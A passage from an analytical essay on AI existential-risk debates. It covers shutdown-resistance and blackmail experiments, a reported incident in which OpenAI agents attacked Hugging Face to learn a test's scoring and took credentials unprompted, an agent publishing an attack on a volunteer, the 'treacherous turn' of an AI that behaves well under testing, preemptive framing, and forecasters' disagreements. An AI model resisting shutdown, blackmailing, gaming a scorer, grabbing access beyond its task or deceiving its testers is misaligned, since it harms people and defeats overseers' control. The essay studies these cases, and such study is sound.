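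Neither explanation fits every row. Role play might explain the last two, because human stories often involve blackmail and loyalty. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves off stage. They also point out that Anthropic's story put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

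If role play causes the behaviour, a less theatrical prompt should weaken it. Palisade tried this by replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down". Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models. Anthropic found more blackmail in runs where the model's reasoning stated that the situation was real. That counts somewhat against role play, though a character in a story also treats the story as real. A better test would compare two models trained identically, except that one's training data contained no stories about rogue AI.

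The actor comparison is also less reassuring when the model can affect real systems. Anthropic (2026) cites a case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software library, and the agent published an attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. The attack was real for the volunteer whether or not the agent was playing a part. The explanation for the behavior still matters for prevention, because clearer orders should stop a confused model, while a model that imitates rogue AI may need different training.

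Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program grades automatically. One reader of Palisade's results suggested an interpretation that others had missed, that the models acted as if a hidden grader were always watching. The reader ran Palisade's code with new instructions that gave a model points for accepting shutdown once the notice arrived. Under these instructions, warning the models that they would never run again made no appreciable difference. The result needed confirmation because the reader had adjusted the wording on two of the models, but the reader had predicted it in advance.

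### The agents that wanted to know the scoring

In July 2026, a year after that suggestion, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first said that the agents had been trying to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigating for METR and Redwood Research, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

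Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. They had already found another way to produce the right answers, but believed that a scorer would check their method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. This closely fits the reader's hidden marker.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for joining, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials that the group could share. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 per cent.

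The agents' behavior fits Omohundro's prediction about resources. Many of them acquired other people's credentials without being told to, because the credentials might be useful later. His prediction about self-protection fits less well, because some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the outcome. One concluded, "Sacrifice rational," while it still had a very large budget left.

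Bostrom's exception for software that can copy itself may apply here. Several of the volunteers also thought they had already lost their chance of passing, in which case staying on would not have helped them. But an agent that cared only about its own task would also have had no reason to help the others. Twenty-one of the 100 cited helping peers or the group, a motive the coffee robot does not have. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain this motive.

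DeepMind's explanation of the maths test does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Gemini had often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." This also counts against LeCun's view that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked.

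The incident offers little support for the strongest claim about drives, that AI systems would pursue power until people had permanently lost it. The agents were trying to pass a test. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, which it considered manipulative. But these objections seldom changed what agents did, and although a handful considered alerting a human, none tried.

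All these figures are tentative. The investigators had six days to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the motives and had no time to check its work in detail. The same model had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its behaviour, as Summerfield and colleagues warn.

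Even if the reported motive is accurate, it has two possible explanations. The agents may have pursued a high score because OpenAI had assigned them a test, or because training had made them seek high scores wherever they could. To tell these apart, researchers could give agents a task in which the user's stated purpose conflicts with the scoring rule, and tell them that the user does not care about the score. Agents trying to do what people had asked would then ignore the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not run any such test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

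## Answering opponents before they speak: preemptive framing and its effects

People who think a capable AI would hide its aims can explain a shutdown experiment that finds nothing wrong, and people who think AI companies exaggerate danger to attract money can explain one that finds many problems. Either group can give its explanation before the results arrive, so that the audience gives the results less weight. The philosopher Endre Begby named this move in *Evidential Preemption* (2021) and argued that listeners can be rational to accept it.

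### Begby's argument

In the simplest form of preemptive framing, the speaker says, "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama. He said that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing workers and the cost of doing business. O'Reilly gave no evidence that the recession was unimportant, but viewers who later heard Obama mention it would be expecting this and would suppose that O'Reilly had already taken the recession into account.

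Begby calls this neutralisation. The other form is source discrediting, in which the speaker gives the audience a reason to distrust whoever will raise the objection. A speaker who says "Critics will say today's models are harmless, but the next ones won't be" is trying to neutralise the objection, while one who says "The people who say so are on the companies' payroll" is trying to discredit its source.

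Begby argues that preemption can change what it is rational to believe, as well as what people are inclined to believe. If I have good reason to believe a speaker about wages, I also have good reason to think the speaker has weighed the evidence about wages properly. It would then be inconsistent to accept the claim and ignore the speaker's warning about coming objections. Begby adds the Bayesian argument that, other things being equal, evidence changes our beliefs more when it surprises us. A warning makes the objection expected, so the objection should change our beliefs less.

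Suppose a listener is 50 per cent confident in a claim. Smith, an expert, asserts it, and the listener thinks Smith is four times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. That raises the listener's confidence to 80 per cent. Then Jones, who also seems sincere, denies the claim, and the listener thinks this denial is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds in favour of the claim fall to two to one, or 67 per cent. If Smith had warned that Jones would deny it, Begby thinks the listener could reasonably have stayed at about 80 per cent.

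Begby recognises that speakers can abuse preemption, and calls the abuse "epistemic grooming". But he also thinks preemption can help people who lack the time or knowledge to sort through complicated evidence. For example, a doctor may reasonably warn a patient that a drug's leaflet lists alarming side effects that hardly anyone gets.

### Does the warning itself count for anything?

Butzer agrees that preemption often persuades people, but denies that the warning itself gives them a reason to discount the opposing claims they hear later. Butzer argues that if a stranger says it is 2 pm and adds that others may say it is 4 pm, you should trust the stranger less than if they had told you only the time. Begby had anticipated this kind of case and replied that it lacks an explanation of why others would be wrong or would want to mislead you. He expects preemption to work best on subjects where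 people already assume that the two sides are hostile.

Butzer imagines a passer-by who says that the US Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade* and that others will defend the decision. The warning carries no weight, because you have no reason to trust a passer-by on constitutional law. If a law professor says the same, you may reasonably ignore most people who disagree, but you could have done so without the warning, because you already trusted the professor more. If an equally eminent professor disagrees, the first one's warning does not help. Butzer concludes that preemption gets all its force from the speaker's reliability.

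In the example above, then, the listener learns of the disagreement when Smith says Jones will disagree, and their confidence should fall to 67 per cent at once. As Begby predicted, little changes when Jones speaks, but only because the listener's confidence has already fallen.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly had made a related objection from the principle that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it supports. Suppose Smith and Jones are equally expert, each plans to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which of them you meet first. If the first warning neutralised the second, your view would depend on the coin. In 2024 Begby conceded this case, though he suspected that order might matter when evidence concerns the reliability of other evidence. He proposed a different case, in which you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. He argued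 that Smith's warning then tells you that Jones is unreliable, and that without it you might have believed Jones. Butzer answers that you have still learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees, and that this must carry some weight immediately. Butzer ends by predicting that Begby will have much to say in reply and assuring readers that any defence will fail.

Begby's last case seems partly right. Smith has told you both that Jones will disagree and that Jones's disagreement is worthless. If Smith knows that Jones would deny the claim whether or not it was true, that is evidence about Jones, and you may remain 80 per cent confident. But the worthlessness of Jones's disagreement is a separate claim, and listeners can ask Smith to support it.

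### Refutation and inoculation

A speaker who answers an objection in advance gives the audience something to check. O'Reilly could have compared wages in industries that the recession hit hard with wages in those it spared. That would have given his viewers a reason to reject Obama's explanation and Obama's supporters an argument to attack.

By analogy with vaccination, psychologists use "inoculation" to mean showing people a weakened version of a misleading argument, usually with an explanation of what is wrong with it, so that they will resist the full version later. Begby also writes that preemption can "inoculate" an audience, but preemption does not require such an explanation.

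A 2017 trial by Sander van der Linden and colleagues measured how much an explanation adds to a warning. The researchers told Americans that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, which raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Almost all of that gain disappeared when participants also saw a petition supposedly signed by thousands of scientists who disagreed. A brief warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about 6.5 points of the gain. A longer warning, which also pointed out that the petition's listed signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved nearly 13 points.

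A warning without specific reasons therefore had some effect, and adding reasons roughly doubled it. But the petition was misleading, so the trial does not show whether a warning would make people equally resistant to good evidence, which was Begby's concern.

### Predictions about sceptics

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm mainly lets people leave without fear of looking foolish, and that no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

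Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that in the last years before AGI, heads of research groups would still be calling the worry foolish and saying it should not distract people from "real, respectable concerns" such as loan software that absorbs human biases. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* did argue that talk of doomsday distracted from AI's present harms. But people who work on present harms would probably have objected in this way whether or not AGI was dangerous, so the successful prediction is little evidence for his view. It also does not answer the objection, because the essay does not show whether concern about extinction takes money from research on bias.

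The essay also discredits its opponents by explaining their confidence as a wish to look sensible. Its evidence included a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, but only 44 years until machines could do every task. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to the researchers' sense of which answer was socially desirable. Readers pointed out that the researchers asked about every occupation had first estimated when several particular occupations would be automated. They may have felt that the last occupation had to come later than those, an ordinary explanation that is easy to miss when a theory about people's motives is already available.

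Elsewhere Yudkowsky did answer objections with reasons. When researchers said that AGI must be far off because they had no idea how to build it, he replied that Wilbur Wright, two years before achieving powered flight, thought it was fifty years away. When they said that current AI took enormous effort, he replied that a graduate student could now do in a week anything the field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Critics can dispute both replies, for instance by listing technologies that seemed fifty years away and did take that long.

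Yudkowsky also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions, one a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other a score of 80 to 90 per cent on a test of what pronouns refer to. Asking this question was much better than predicting what sceptics would say, because answering meant committing to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

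Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, combined useful clarification with insult. He expected critics to say he was demanding perfect safety, so he stated a lower standard. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This kept the discussion to what he had claimed. He then added that anybody who thought he wanted more had "failed at reading comprehension", which gave readers a reason not to ask what he meant.

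In one passage in the list, Yudkowsky mentioned a serious objection without fully answering it. He argued that evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, yet people invented contraception once they became clever enough, and that AI may similarly depart from what its developers trained it for. He wrote that people would "perhaps rationalize" reasons why the comparison fails. One such reason is that gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network, has less of an information bottleneck than evolution, which can only pass on what fits in the genes. He replied that people should not ignore evolution, because it is the only process anyone has seen produce general intelligence. That is a reason to give the comparison some weight, but it doesn't address the bottleneck. The word "rationalize" also suggests that people who raise the objection chose their conclusion first.

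In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put prepared answers to common objections online. Prepared answers are refutations if they give reasons, and they save everybody time. But the defenders also write the objections, and may choose versions that are easy to answer. In March 2026, a public event at Harvard about the book partly avoided this problem. The physicist Greg Kestin collected objections in advance from academics and AI safety researchers, among others, and put them to Soares on stage.

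### Science fiction, doomers and distraction

Sceptics often compare the case for AI risk to *The Terminator*, as LeCun and Zador did in the title of their 2019 article. Screenwriters would make films about robot revolts whether or not such revolts were possible, so the resemblance is not evidence either way. The comparison can still lead listeners to dismiss the argument before they hear it, because the claim that an AI might resist shutdown will remind them of a film plot they already find ridiculous.

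The comparison does fit some of the literature. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many described AI in human terms. Some made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious or aware of their own mortality. This is a good criticism of those papers, but Russell's coffee robot needs neither consciousness nor a fear of death. The review also covered only papers in two academic databases, which excludes most of the essays and online exchanges in which people developed the arguments.

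They go further by writing that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and can only be more or less plausible. Readers who accept this have a reason to discount any later result, whichever side it favours. The claim is true of the whole story, from today's AI to human extinction, but not of all its parts, since researchers have tested whether models interfere with shutdown and whether clearer instructions stop them.

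"Doomer" is a clear case of source discrediting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives it and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate. Calling someone a doomer suggests that their temperament explains their conclusion. The label also hides large differences of opinion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent and Carlsmith first put it at 5 per cent, but listeners who have heard both called doomers may expect the same argument from each.

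The charge of distraction has more content, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as an argument with premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
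4. It turns legislators' attention to future systems.

If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claim that worry about extinction distracts from current harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Attention to one kind of harm may also increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible, and their evidence consists largely of examples. Nobody knows what legislators would have done if extinction had never come up. But critics who still believe in the distraction can now say which of the four effects they think is real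 and look for better evidence of it.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that the risk is small. It is about the effects of talking about extinction, which matter in a deliberation about where to direct money and attention. A sceptic who uses it in an inquiry into whether AI will seek power has changed the subject.

One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. It would be fairer for a sceptic to treat this affiliation as a reason to check the paper's premises carefully than as grounds for dismissing the paper. The premises are easy to check because the paper lists them.

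Swoboda and colleagues also examined the claim that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was worried about existential risk, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence once it existed, because by definition it greatly exceeds them in virtually every field, including persuasion. This reply is also preemptive, since it rules out every safeguard in advance, including ones that nobody has thought of. It works against anyone who expects to outwit a superintelligence, but the definition doesn't establish that developers will build one before they have had years to learn from weaker systems.

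### Do the people giving the warnings mean them?

Some critics judge warnings of extinction by a standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that honest communication has to be true, sincere and right by the norms that apply to it. They argue that the warnings fail on all three counts. The warnings are untrue, they say, because intelligence is not a property of the brain's matter, so it makes no sense to expect engineers to build a superior version. Bostrom could answer this objection directly by saying that a machine might predict and plan well without any inner life.

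Critics argue that AI executives' warnings are insincere because the executives are building AI themselves and the warnings make their products look powerful. The critics concede that some people who give the warnings may believe them. A person can say something true for a bad reason, so insincerity affects only how much weight a warning should carry.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI company's chief executive would warn the public if the danger were real, and a 50 per cent chance if it were not. The warning is then only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so listeners can almost ignore it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google mainly to be free to criticise it, so his figures might be 60 and 20 per cent, which would make his warning three times as likely if the danger is real. These numbers are invented, but they show why suspicion of companies does not carry over to everyone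 who agrees with them. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products, so executives who do the opposite may deserve slightly more attention than the critics give them.

### The treacherous turn

The most important preemptive argument in the dispute concerns evidence from AI's own behaviour. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and acts on those goals once nobody can stop it. *AGI Ruin* applies the same reasoning to testing. An AI that understands its situation can choose what to show its developers, so they cannot rely on its behaviour to reveal what it wants to hide.

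The reasoning is valid. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is deceptive, and that a safe AI would pass every test. How much they learn from a pass depends on how often a deceptive AI would also pass.

| Chance that a deceptive AI passes each test | Probability of deception after 1 pass | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.07% |

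In the first row, both kinds of AI are certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the developers learn nothing from any number of passes. In the third row, each pass is very weak evidence, but a hundred passes almost rule out deception. That holds only if each test gives the AI a fresh chance to slip. If the AI can recognise every test of a certain kind, the hundredth pass on such tests adds no evidence beyond the first.

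The first row also implies that a failure is not evidence of deception, because two kinds of AI that are equally likely to pass a test are equally likely to fail it. People who cite the treacherous turn sometimes overlook this. Anyone who treats failures as warnings has to accept that passes are mildly reassuring, though a failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass. If a safe AI fails 1 per cent of the time through ordinary mistakes and a deceptive one fails 3 per cent of the time, a single failure raises the probability of deception from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, while a single pass lowers it only to 9.8 per cent. A hundred passes in a row would lower it from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

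It is therefore reasonable to cite one alarming result and be unimpressed by one reassuring one. But each reassuring result should still make a person a little less worried, and a long and varied series should make them much less worried. If their estimate of the danger never falls, they are using the treacherous turn to shield it from evidence. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by blaming every alarming result on a badly written prompt and treating every reassuring one as proof of safety.

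The prediction is fair when its author makes it before the test, explains why the AI would behave well, and says where else the difference would show. It might show inside the network, in situations the AI does not recognise as tests, or in weaker systems that try to deceive people but do it badly. *AGI Ruin* partly meets this standard. It suggests that researchers could deliberately produce dangerous behaviour early, in the laboratory, though Yudkowsky doubted that they would anticipate every problem. He also wrote that nobody knew what was happening inside large networks, and that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. There are reasons for each of these points, but together they mean that very little developers could have observed in 2022 would have counted against him.

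A test with a likelihood ratio of 1 also leaves people's beliefs unchanged, whether they started out thinking deception 95 per cent likely or 5 per cent likely. The treacherous turn removes one reason for thinking an AI safe, which matters a great deal to a company that has to justify releasing it, but it gives no reason for thinking the AI deceptive. To argue that, the worried side has to go back to its arguments about which goals training produces.

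### What surveys of audiences have found

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many experts therefore accepted something like the theory's conclusion without knowing the theory.

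People who knew more of the theory were more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety. The links were also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

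Field also came closest to testing how the wording of an argument affects experts. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but opinions moved only slightly and Field found no significant difference between the passages. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. The passages also differed in author, subject and tone, so even a large effect would not have shown which of these mattered.

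*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at the Harvard event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 per cent to about 70. The mean rose less, from 50.5 per cent to 56.9, and most respondents did not change their answer.

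| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, far too few to show a trend. The smaller changes among people familiar with the arguments are better established. These people may have changed less because they had already taken the arguments into account. But if the arguments persuade people and the effect lasts, the familiar group should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. The groups did not differ significantly beforehand, and afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps the familiar group had also heard good replies. It is also possible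 that the only newcomers who go to a talk with that title are already worried.

The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a fluent speaker could equally have made a hard question seem easier than it is.

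Neither study isolates the effect of preemption, and no published study appears to have done so for arguments about AI. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving everyone the same case for AI risk, followed a week later by the same objection from a real critic. Participants would be randomly split into three equal groups, which would get no warning of the objection, a warning without an answer, or a warning with an answer. If individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 6 points between two groups would take about 270 people in each. Half of each group could hear the case from an expert and half from a stranger, to test whether the warning's effect depends on trust in the speaker, as Butzer argues. The experiment could then be repeated with a sceptic's case and an objection from a critic who is worried about AI.

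## The forecasters' experiment of 2023: eight weeks of organised disagreement

Field's participants read a single passage about AI risk, and the Harvard audience listened for about an hour. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed, a format called an adversarial collaboration. Half of them thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, and half thought the danger serious. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. The team's journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

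The Forecasting Research Institute had encountered the same disagreement in 2022, when it ran its four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions) and 89 experts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. Neither group persuaded the other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had to discuss a dozen other questions at the same time. The 2023 project gave participants more time and kept them to one subject.

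### Who took part and what they did

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The organisers sought 11 concerned participants who were likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI.

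The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Everyone then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Together with the organisers they produced about 250 ideas, which the organisers narrowed to 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

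The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
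| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not move in any clear direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the debate explains only part of this. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI, which governments and the public had begun to take more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One credited the forum discussions, which had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without killing everyone.

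One sceptic, who had started at 0.000001 per cent, changed the forecast by reasoning alone. The sceptic saw about a 50 per cent chance that the next seven years would change that figure, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence. The participants might not have understood each other. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or in the longer run. Or they might have disagreed about something more basic than AI.

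### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everybody would be very hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved problem and expected instrumental convergence. One sceptic imitated the other side's irritation by complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

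This was a better check on understanding than Hanson had when he wrote out Yudkowsky's argument in 2008, because each side wrote out the other's argument and the organisers could compare the answers. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' version of that list left this out, although it may be the most important difference between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

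### How to score a crux

To find out whether expectations about 2030 explained the gap, the study needed a way to compare cruxes. A good crux is a question whose answer is reasonably uncertain and would change what somebody believes.

In an example from the report, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 per cent, and if it does not, her estimate will fall to 15.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. She expects her estimate to move by an average of 5.6 percentage points, up or down.

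The study did not score cruxes in percentage points, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent doubles the risk and often means more than a move from 15 to 18. It measured the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q* on a logarithmic scale:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The value of a question is the average of this distance over its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's distance is 0.00797 if AI copies itself and 0.00266 if it does not, so the value is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question gives her about 2 per cent of the most she could learn. That percentage was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

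### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other.

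The report works through the case of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Both names are aliases.

| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that METR would find the abilities at 15 per cent, and Yael put it at 31.5 per cent. The study combined these into a single figure of about 22 per cent. Their expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35 per cent, hence the headline finding that one of the best cruxes would close about 5 per cent of the gap.

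Nearly all of that comes from Yael worrying less if METR finds nothing. Among all the sceptics, the median forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if METR found these abilities, but the median sceptic gave only a 1 per cent chance that METR would find them.

Arithmetic limits how much anyone at 0.1 per cent can expect to change. A sceptic who thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of later moving above 1 per cent would already have to be above 0.1 per cent. If some question had been likely to close most of the gap, the gap would already have been smaller. The 5 per cent figure therefore means that neither side expected to see the evidence that would move the sceptics most, not that evidence would fail to move people.

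The two groups also wanted to know different things. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast at all if that happened. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. They also wanted to know whether technology able to kill everyone was coming, since many of their doubts were about how hard human extinction would be to cause.

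Six questions had no value to the median member of either group. One was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models pursuing convergent subgoals. The median concerned participant thought this 65 per cent likely and the median sceptic 14 per cent. One concerned participant would not have changed their view much because such behaviour is easy to demonstrate, and another thought the forecast meaningless without knowing who would judge what counted. People on both sides had therefore said, two years before the shutdown experiments, that demonstrations of roughly that kind would not settle much.

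The forecasters also disagreed about rapid economic growth and what it would imply. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 2 per cent, that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come. Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to agree on what growth would look like before takeoff, whereas these forecasters could agree on a measure of growth and still draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

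### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI brings about at least one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
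| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they need not add up.)

Timing was an important part of the disagreement between the two groups, but not all of it. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Yet the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics were in effect predicting a takeoff that lasts for centuries. They expected the last few tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned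 group.

But the question also changed to cover a wider list of outcomes as well as a longer period. For the period before 2100 alone, the wider list raises the sceptics' median from 0.12 per cent to 7.6 per cent, about sixty times as much, while the concerned group's rises only from 20 per cent to 35 per cent. The bad outcome the sceptics considered most likely before 2100, at 4 per cent, was that people would deliberately use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. That outcome does not involve AI systems seeking power, so the groups were partly agreeing about a different danger.

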